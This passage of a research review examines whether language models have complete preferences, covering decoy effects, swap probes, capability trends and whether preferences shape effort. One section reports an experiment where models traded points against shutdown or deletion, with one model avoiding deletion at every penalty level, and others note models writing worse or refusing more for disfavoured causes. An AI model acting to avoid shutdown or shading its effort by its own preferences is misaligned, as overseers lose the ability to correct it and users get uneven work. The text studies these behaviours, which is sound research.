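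We can detect some of these models with a different menu. Of the two scoring functions for flats, one weights location at 60% and space at 40%, and the other reverses the weights. We add a flat called Bridge, which scores 4 for location and 6 for space.

| Flat | 60% location, 40% space | 40% location, 60% space |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Bridge | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Orchard | 4.4 | 5.6 |

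The functions disagree about all three pairs, so an agent that follows the unanimity rule has a gap for each pair. If it chooses at random among unranked options, it takes each flat a third of the time when offered all three. An agent that follows one function, picked at random in each run, takes Harbour or Orchard, each half the time. This second agent violates the Condorcet axiom, because it never takes Bridge from the full menu, although it takes Bridge in half the trials against either of the others.

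If the model stops choosing Bridge, the middle option, when the menu is larger, it is probably switching between a few rankings. Choosing Bridge doesn't rule out switching, because one of the rankings could put Bridge at the top.

### Decoys

The menu {A, A+, B} is also the standard menu for testing decoys. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) ran such tests on language models, using a design from a 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues. Researchers first offer two comparable options, then add a decoy that is worse than one of them in every respect but not worse than the other. In our example, A is a decoy for A+. The attraction effect occurs if adding the decoy makes the option that beats it more popular.

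Both a gap and an attraction effect violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. They change different odds, however:

- With a gap, adding A+ to {A, B} takes the odds of A against B from even to zero, because A drops out.
- With an attraction effect, adding A to {A+, B} shifts the odds between A+ and B towards A+.

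Suppose a model splits evenly between A+ and B, but takes A+ 70% of the time when A is also on the menu. The even split is consistent with a gap. The rise to 70% is a decoy effect, which could occur with or without a gap. To distinguish a decoy effect from a gap, researchers can compare the menus {A+, B, A} and {A+, B, B−}, where B− is a worse version of B. A decoy effect should favour A+ on the first menu and B on the second, whereas a gap resolved by a coin flip should give an even split between A+ and B on both. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses a similar comparison that also keeps the number of options the same. It replaces the third of three responses and checks whether a model's ranking of the first two reverses.

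On their own, violations of the standard axiom are weak evidence of incomplete preferences. In the economist Bouacida's experiment on people, complete and transitive preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices. Allowing incomplete preferences explained no more of the participants' choice sets, but allowing choices to depend on the menu raised the figure to 96%. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because a theory that lets choices vary with the menu rules out very little.

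### Added options in language models

Early decoy experiments on language models tested systems that are now old. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they depended on the decoy's qualifications, and an initial test of GPT-4 on mechanical engineers showed none. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it appears to be in the middle of the range. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report both effects in several GPT models. They also found a similarity effect, in which a new option draws choices mainly from similar options, and a repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes the option that beats it less popular.

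The most careful measurement is of classification, where one answer is correct, rather than preference. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Jev sorted banking queries, other requests and news stories into categories. For each text, they measured the odds of the correct label against the strongest wrong one, then added a third label.

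| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26 to 0.31 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24 to 0.32 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43 to 0.52 |

The figures are for the banking queries and other requests, and they already allow for variation between identical calls. The odds shifted by factors of about 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds between the other labels.

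The direction of the shifts suggests a similarity effect rather than an attraction effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, whereas an attraction effect would have made it more likely. Adding the paraphrase, which in effect offered the same option twice, lowered the correct label's probability only from 66% to 64%. Fixed odds would have lowered it to 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wording, so Jev did not treat the two as interchangeable.

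Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by listing the labels in a prompt and reading their probabilities. One extra label typically moved the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, which would raise a 50% share to between 67% and 75%, still far below the 96% that the noisy complete agent gives to A+. In Jev, the shift also grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255 when the extra labels came from unrelated subjects. Tests for gaps should therefore use short menus of equal length.

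Some models may be too sensitive to added options for the test. When Buchanan and Foster added an inferior third portfolio, Gemma 4 31B's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. The factor was about 5.6 for GPT-4o, 3.0 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Sampling error may inflate the figures for models whose exact probabilities are unavailable, because the index counts a shift in either direction as a violation.

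Buchanan and Foster suggest that the sensitivity to position that makes models treat identical portfolios differently also makes their odds unstable. The two problems often occur together, but Ministral 3 8B scored 0.824 for keeping its odds stable despite scoring only 0.088 for treating identical portfolios alike.

Position also affects other models' choices from menus of three. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products. Being listed first lowered a product's chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points, with the smallest drop for Claude Sonnet 4 and the largest for DeepSeek R1. Researchers using {A, A+, B} should therefore present the menu in all six orders.

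*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the software package PrefGraph, describes another test that might be worth repeating. In one example, GPT-4o mini chooses to give a job applicant a phone screening rather than put the application on hold, but chooses the hold when rejection is added as a third option. The documentation also reports that only 8 to 12% of menus produced mixed answers over 20 trials, which would leave few menus where the model might lack a preference and choose at random. However, some of the documentation's figures contradict each other, and it covers only one older model.

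### Offering swaps one after another

A series of choices can also reveal gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent owns the kayak (A). We offer to swap it for the horse (B), and then to swap the horse for the same kayak with a cracked seat (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between the horse and either kayak.

If it flips a coin whenever it has no preference, it accepts both swaps in a quarter of runs and ends up with the cracked kayak. It has then exchanged a good kayak for a worse one, although neither swap went against its preferences.

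The agent could avoid this by never taking an option worse than one it has already passed up. Its response to the same offer would then depend on its history. It would always refuse the cracked kayak if it had given up the good one for the horse, but would still accept it half the time if it had owned the horse from the start.

Independent noise does not produce this difference, because a noisy agent would accept the cracked kayak at the same rate, whether 2% or 50%, regardless of what had happened before. An agent with complete and transitive preferences doesn't need the rule. If it willingly gave up the good kayak for the horse, it considers the horse at least as good as the good kayak, and therefore better than the cracked one.

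A model whose ranking changes between runs can appear to follow the rule. If it ranks horses above kayaks in half its runs, it gives up the good kayak only in those runs, and then refuses the cracked one. Researchers can prevent this by writing the first swap into the prompt instead of letting the model make it. The model then accepts the cracked kayak in the half of runs where it ranks kayaks above horses.

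Writing the history into the prompt introduces other effects. Reading about a good kayak might make a cracked one look worse. The hiring study found some evidence of such "phantom" decoys, which are options that the model reads about but can't choose. A model might also keep the horse simply because the prompt says it chose the horse before. A few extra conditions help to separate these explanations. The table gives the share of trials in which a model holding the horse accepts the cracked kayak:

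| Agent | No history | Neighbour owns a good kayak | Gave up a good kayak for the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences with noise | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Gap and coin flip, no rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap and coin flip, with the rule | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Ranking that changes between runs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Compares the offer with any better kayak | 50% | Lower | Lower |
| Sticks to its earlier choice | 50% | 50% | Lower |

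The first row assumes that the agent values the good kayak and the horse equally. To test whether a model follows the rule or just sticks to its earlier choice, we can offer something unrelated, such as a piano that the model picks over the horse half the time. The rule gives no reason to refuse the piano, because it is not worse than the kayak. A model that sticks to its earlier choice would refuse the piano more often too.

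Tests also need to check whether defaults affect a model's choices. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) adapted a decision task designed for people to test leading models with defaults, suggestions and other nudges. The study covered 14 models, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Telling a model that it already owns a horse may make keeping the horse a default, so that the model refuses swaps in every condition. The first column measures this effect.

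### Testing a model that has no memory

Buchanan and Foster put each question in a separate session so that one prompt could not influence the next. A language model carries nothing over between such sessions, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on its past choices, such as giving up a kayak five prompts earlier. Even a model that would otherwise follow the rule perfectly would answer like the coin-flipper that has no such rule.

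Sending several questions together doesn't necessarily make a model treat them as a sequence. Jev accepts many questions in one call, but Rajput and colleagues found that adding up to 128 unrelated questions, or one related question, changed the average probability of an answer by less than 0.0006. The history of earlier choices has to be included in the question the model is answering.

Researchers can therefore run a sequential probe if the whole series takes place in one conversation or the prompt describes the earlier swaps. The result then applies to the model together with that record of the swaps. An agent that keeps a log of its actions might follow the rule while the log is in its prompt and break it once the log is removed. Researchers could edit the log to see whether the agent's refusals depend on the entry about the kayak. None of the language model studies described so far includes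 a probe of this kind.

### A fixed rule for every menu

Agent (c) has gaps between flats but always settles them by taking the flat with the highest sum, so neither larger menus nor sequences of choices reveal the gaps. From any menu, it takes the same flat as an agent whose complete preferences follow the sum, so it satisfies even the standard axiom. Each swap it accepts raises the sum, so it never ends up with a flat worse than one it gave up, and it doesn't need to remember its past choices to avoid this.

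Nishimura and Ok face this problem when they infer an agent's sure rankings from its choices. Many sets of sure rankings can fit the same choices, so their method picks the set that implies the least indecision. For agent (c), that set is a complete ranking. An observer can use this method to infer a minimum amount of indecision, which is zero for an agent with a fixed rule for every menu.

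## Whether coherence grows with capability and carries over to behaviour

The claim that language models are acquiring complete preferences rests on comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues plotted their three measures of coherence against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. Models with higher scores chose more decisively and produced fewer preference cycles (below 1% for the largest models), and a utility function predicted more of their held-out choices.

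Similar trends appeared in choices that involve risk. An agent that maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The utilities of models with higher MMLU scores came closer to this rule, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. In that version, the correlation between MMLU score and the size of the deviation from the rule was −0.68. The utilities of larger models also resembled each other more closely.

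All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering. They also differ greatly in ability, and the 33 listed in the appendix range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion. Of the 33, 28 belong to four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo), so they provide fewer than 33 independent pieces of evidence.

MMLU also tests some of the same skills as a forced choice, because a model has to read several lettered options and answer with the right letter. A model that can't do this reliably will get a low MMLU score and will also answer forced choices erratically. The lower end of the trend may therefore show little more than models becoming able to take the test. *Incoherent Values?* tested newer models on its value ladders and found no consistent advantage for larger ones.

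### Twenty newer models that had to start the task

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same trends in 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead of MMLU, because many of these models score close to the maximum on MMLU.

The researchers offered each model two pieces of work and told it to start on whichever one it chose. In one experiment, the model picked one of two questions and answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora and covered nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. A language model wrote the other 20 to prompt the kind of essay that models write when they can choose any topic. In another experiment, the model picked one of two tasks from GDPval, a benchmark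 of professional work, and began it. The researchers cut these answers off after 300 tokens, but had not told the models this before they chose.

Wang and colleagues compare this design to experiments in which people receive the option they choose, which gives them a reason to choose honestly. The comparison works only if a model cares which task it does, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. The design makes the choice less hypothetical than one between a kayak and a horse. But the models could not decline both tasks, so the choice is still forced and the design cannot record a preferential gap.

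The researchers counted preference cycles in the raw choices. They also calculated "preference strength", which is decisiveness based on fitted choice frequencies instead of observed ones. They fitted these frequencies with a Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model, and included a term for position effects. The table shows how both measures correlated with capability. r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and ρ compares only their rank order.

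| Measure | All 20 models | Without strongly position-biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles, questions | r = −0.67, ρ = −0.65 | r = −0.60 (p = 0.02), ρ = −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Strength, questions | r = 0.51, ρ = 0.52 | Fit already allows for position |
| Cycles, work tasks | r = −0.41 to −0.63 on six other capability measures | r = −0.25 (p = 0.42), ρ = −0.22 (p = 0.48) |
| Strength, work tasks | r = 0.55, ρ = 0.60 | Fit already allows for position |

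With all the models included, the results support Mazeika and colleagues. The trend for questions also held when Wang and colleagues replaced the index with six other measures, including people's votes on which model gives better answers. The trend therefore does not depend on measuring capability with a multiple-choice exam.

### How much of the trend is position?

Wang and colleagues counted a model as strongly position-biased if it would choose one position at least 76% of the time between two equally attractive options. This excluded six models from the question results and seven from the work-task results. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, favouring the first of two equally attractive work tasks by 257 to 1.

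Each model appears to have compared each pair only once, in a random order, so a strong position effect makes its choices look random. On the questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first position by about 16 to 1. If it would choose one question over another 76% of the time without a position effect, an effect this strong would reduce that to 57% when the order is random. A model that always answered "A" would produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three, whatever it preferred.

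Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever their cause. This is reasonable for measuring how coherent the models' behaviour is. But the cause matters for completeness, because a model can stop favouring the answer "A" without ranking any pair it had previously left unranked.

The filtered results don't refute the trend either. On questions, r changed only slightly. On work tasks, only 13 models remained, so a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35. The rise in preference strength is also hard to attribute to position, because the fit had already removed any position effect of constant size.

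Part of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of reasoning. The six least capable models all ran without reasoning, while the six most capable either always reasoned or could decide to. On average, position effects in models without reasoning were more than twice as large on the questions and about four times as large on the work tasks. Testing the same models with reasoning on and off would help separate the two effects.

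### How the trend could arise without filling any gaps

More capable models may read the options more accurately. As with agent (a), less noise would make them more decisive even if their preferences were already complete, and it would also reduce cycles. Suppose a model values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, but noise means it picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes only 69% of the time, and the best over the worst 84% of the time. If it answers once about each pair, it produces a cycle about 16% of the time. Halving the noise raises those frequencies to 84% and 98%, and cuts the rate of cycles to about 4%.

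Weaker position effects would have a similar result. Third, post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, may reward firm answers. A model trained to answer firmly with "A" or "B" might put 95% probability on an option it favours only slightly. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and Wang and colleagues say that without base models they cannot tell which preferences come from post-training.

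More capable models may also break ties by a fixed rule, as agent (c) does, instead of at random. Models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger. This is consistent with fixed rules, because models trained on much the same text could learn the same ones, but they could also be learning the same preferences.

Forced choices can't tell us which explanation is right, but each one makes different predictions for neutral answers and sweetening probes:

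| What changes with capability | "Cannot compare" answers | Sweetening probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps fill | Become rarer, but not on questions that have no answer | Smaller improvements settle the choice |
| Models read better | Stay about as common, and recur on the same pairs | Improved options beat the originals more reliably, but pairs with gaps still split |
| Position effects weaken | Stay about as common, but depend less on where the answer is listed | Pairs split only by position need smaller improvements, but pairs with gaps still split |
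| Training rewards firm answers | Become rarer everywhere, even where they are correct | Fewer pairs split evenly, so there is less to test |
| Tie-breaks become more stable | Stay about as common, even on pairs that forced choices settle firmly | Fewer pairs split evenly, so gaps seem to disappear |

The sweetening probe can distinguish filled gaps from better reading and weaker position effects. It is much less useful for ruling out training for firm answers or stable tie-breaks, because both remove the even splits it needs. Neutral answers are more informative in those two cases. If a larger model stops giving a neutral answer when asked to compare a kayak with a horse, but still gives one when a question lacks the facts needed to answer it, its gaps have probably filled. If neutral answers disappear for both kinds of question, training for firm answers is the better explanation.

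Nobody has yet shown how neutral answers change with capability while including questions with known answers as a check. The answers Mahajan and colleagues published could provide a first look.

It would also help to penalise models for declining, and another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how. They let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. For the same length of output, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reasoned (r = 0.83), but the trend was weaker and not significant among the nine that never did (r = 0.58, p = 0.10). A few dozen temperature conversions might therefore work as a small penalty for some capable models.

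### Do preferred outcomes make models work harder?

A model's choices could follow a stable ranking that affects nothing else it does. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the ranking affects other behaviour, using the utilities they had fitted for seven models. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality.

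Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the outcomes, and compared each pair in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 comparisons and left out ties.

They ran further comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

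| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort improved it in 25. Any average effect of the preferred outcome is probably less than 4 percentage points over chance, compared with about 27 for the plea.

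Zhou and Ackerman also rule out several other explanations. The models were not already doing their best on the ordinary prompt, since a plea for effort easily beat it, yet preferred outcomes brought no improvement. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences do not act as incentives. Their evidence supports this well for the outcomes they took from the fitted rankings. But in the same kind of competition, models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so what a sponsor would fund can affect the quality of a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman did not take these causes from the rankings, but chose ones that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. If the models would also rank them near the bottom in forced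 choices, at least the lower end of the ranking may affect their effort. Fitting utilities to the harmful outcomes along with the others would show where they rank.

### Donation advice, refusals and quiz scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found stronger links between preferences and some kinds of behaviour. They tested five unnamed leading models on 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and separately ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The rankings derived from the pairwise comparisons agreed closely with the direct rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

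The researchers then asked the model for advice in separate conversations. Its recommendations correlated with its own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to support, and at 0.80 to 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients.

This shows that the preferences carry over to advice for someone else. It is weaker evidence that the preferences motivate the models, because choosing a recipient for a user is very similar to choosing one for yourself. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer from their own preferences.

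Refusals are more revealing because the researchers had not asked the models to express a preference by refusing. They repeated each request for advice until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the pair included recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

This also bears on why models decline to choose. Slama and colleagues predicted the number of attempts from both recipients' preference scores and the product of the two scores. Refusals were especially common when both recipients had low scores, which suggests that models sometimes decline because they dislike both options. But if two scores have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so the same result also implies more refusals when the recipients have similar scores, as we would expect if models avoid close comparisons. A regression with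 only one such term can't separate the two explanations. The researchers could separate them by comparing pairs with the same low average score but different gaps between the scores.

Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. In one test, five models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Across 9,427 questions, two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient (rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64), and two showed no significant relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, but this was significant only in a smaller set of questions. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

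The refusal results were also mixed in this test. One model refused more often when it disliked the recipient, another refused more often when it liked the recipient, a third showed no significant pattern, and the other two never refused.

Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on tasks that required software tools, including 53 general problems and 16 cybersecurity challenges. These results are weak evidence against small effects, because the study tested only the five most preferred and five least preferred recipients. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may push models to do well whoever benefits. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that can produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on other behaviour.

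### Trading points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty. They told eight models to maximise their score in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, reduced computing power or more human oversight. They varied the severity of each penalty from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level. In another version, choosing 2 would earn the model free time.

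The researchers tested five kinds of penalty and one reward, for a total of 48 combinations of model and consequence. Severity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 combinations, but the researchers found "meaningful preference coherence" in only 5 and no trade-off in 26. They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures.

A model can fail to make a trade-off and still have a clear preference. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points however severely doing so would restrict its capabilities, as an agent that cared more about the points would. It was just as consistent in avoiding deletion, which it did at every level above zero.

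The standard for coherence was also strict, because a model's choices had to change steadily in one direction as the penalty grew. Mikaelson and colleagues classified Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions as weak because it was "unstable", although its choices shifted by 100 percentage points over the range of penalties. With 50 answers per level, sampling error alone can make a gradual curve reverse briefly. The figure of 5 out of 48 therefore probably understates how often the models responded systematically.

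The width of the transition is more relevant to completeness. On the fitted curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deletion, the probability of choosing 3 falls from 75% to 25% within half a level of severity, so any gap between the extra points and the penalty would have to be narrow. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and reduced computing power, the same fall takes about five levels, from 4 to 9. A gap could explain such a wide transition, but so could complete preferences with a lot of noise. If the model chooses at random within a gap, the choice frequencies should stay flat near 50% there, as on the value ladders. The fitted curve would hide a flat stretch, but the original choice frequencies might show it.

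The game also does not separate preferences from obedience. The prompt says that the goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. A model that avoids shutdown might do so to score more points in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the second possibility by telling the models that the round was the last. The results were mixed and did not fit a purely strategic explanation.

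### Does a preference have to motivate?

Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, much as *The Shutdown Problem* does. By this definition, the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment prefer the outcomes they reliably choose, even if the prospect of those outcomes does not improve their essays. A model's preferences would be complete if, for every pair, it either reliably chose one option or would reliably choose whichever option was clearly improved.

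If a preference requires only reliable choice, the capability trend looks more favourable to completeness. On this view, a model acquires new preferences when it starts to break ties by a stable rule or learns to answer firmly. It also acquires them when it stops misreading the options or favouring "A", if this makes its choices reliable. The rival explanations of the trend would then explain how preferences become more complete.

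But a disposition can be limited to one kind of question. Agent (c), for example, might follow its rule in forced choices but not pay to swap flats. So anyone who claims that a model's preferences are complete under this definition needs to say which kinds of choice the claim covers.

Zhou and Ackerman argue that forced choices have not revealed "desires" that motivate models as similar preferences would motivate people or other animals. On this view, a model prefers one outcome to another only if it would do more to bring about the first. Its preferences would be complete if, for every two outcomes, it would either do more for one than for the other, or do exactly as much for both but more for either one if that outcome clearly improved.

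Under this definition, a model that works equally hard whatever the outcome might be exactly indifferent between all the outcomes, in which case its preferences are complete, or it might not have ranked any of them. A sweetening probe could not distinguish these cases, because it relies on a change that the model counts as an improvement. If the model works no harder for a better kayak than for the original, then by this definition it does not prefer the better one, so the change is not an improvement for it.

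The quality of a model's work may also be too strict a test of its preferences. A surgeon who takes equal care with every patient still likes some more than others, and this might show in whom she invites to dinner. Models trained to be helpful could similarly work equally well for every cause but favour some when they give advice or choose between tasks. However, advice and task choices are themselves choices, so someone who thinks that preferences must motivate may not accept them as sufficient evidence.

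To test for gaps in this stricter sense, researchers would need outcomes that affect how well a model works, perhaps Zhou and Ackerman's harmful causes. Suppose two of these causes lower the quality of a model's essays equally. If the model writes better for a slightly milder version of each cause than for the original, but no better than for the other cause, it would show the same pattern as the woman choosing between accountancy and clowning. The test would need many essays, because the harmful causes lowered the win rate by only about 10 percentage points, and making a cause slightly milder would presumably change it by much less.
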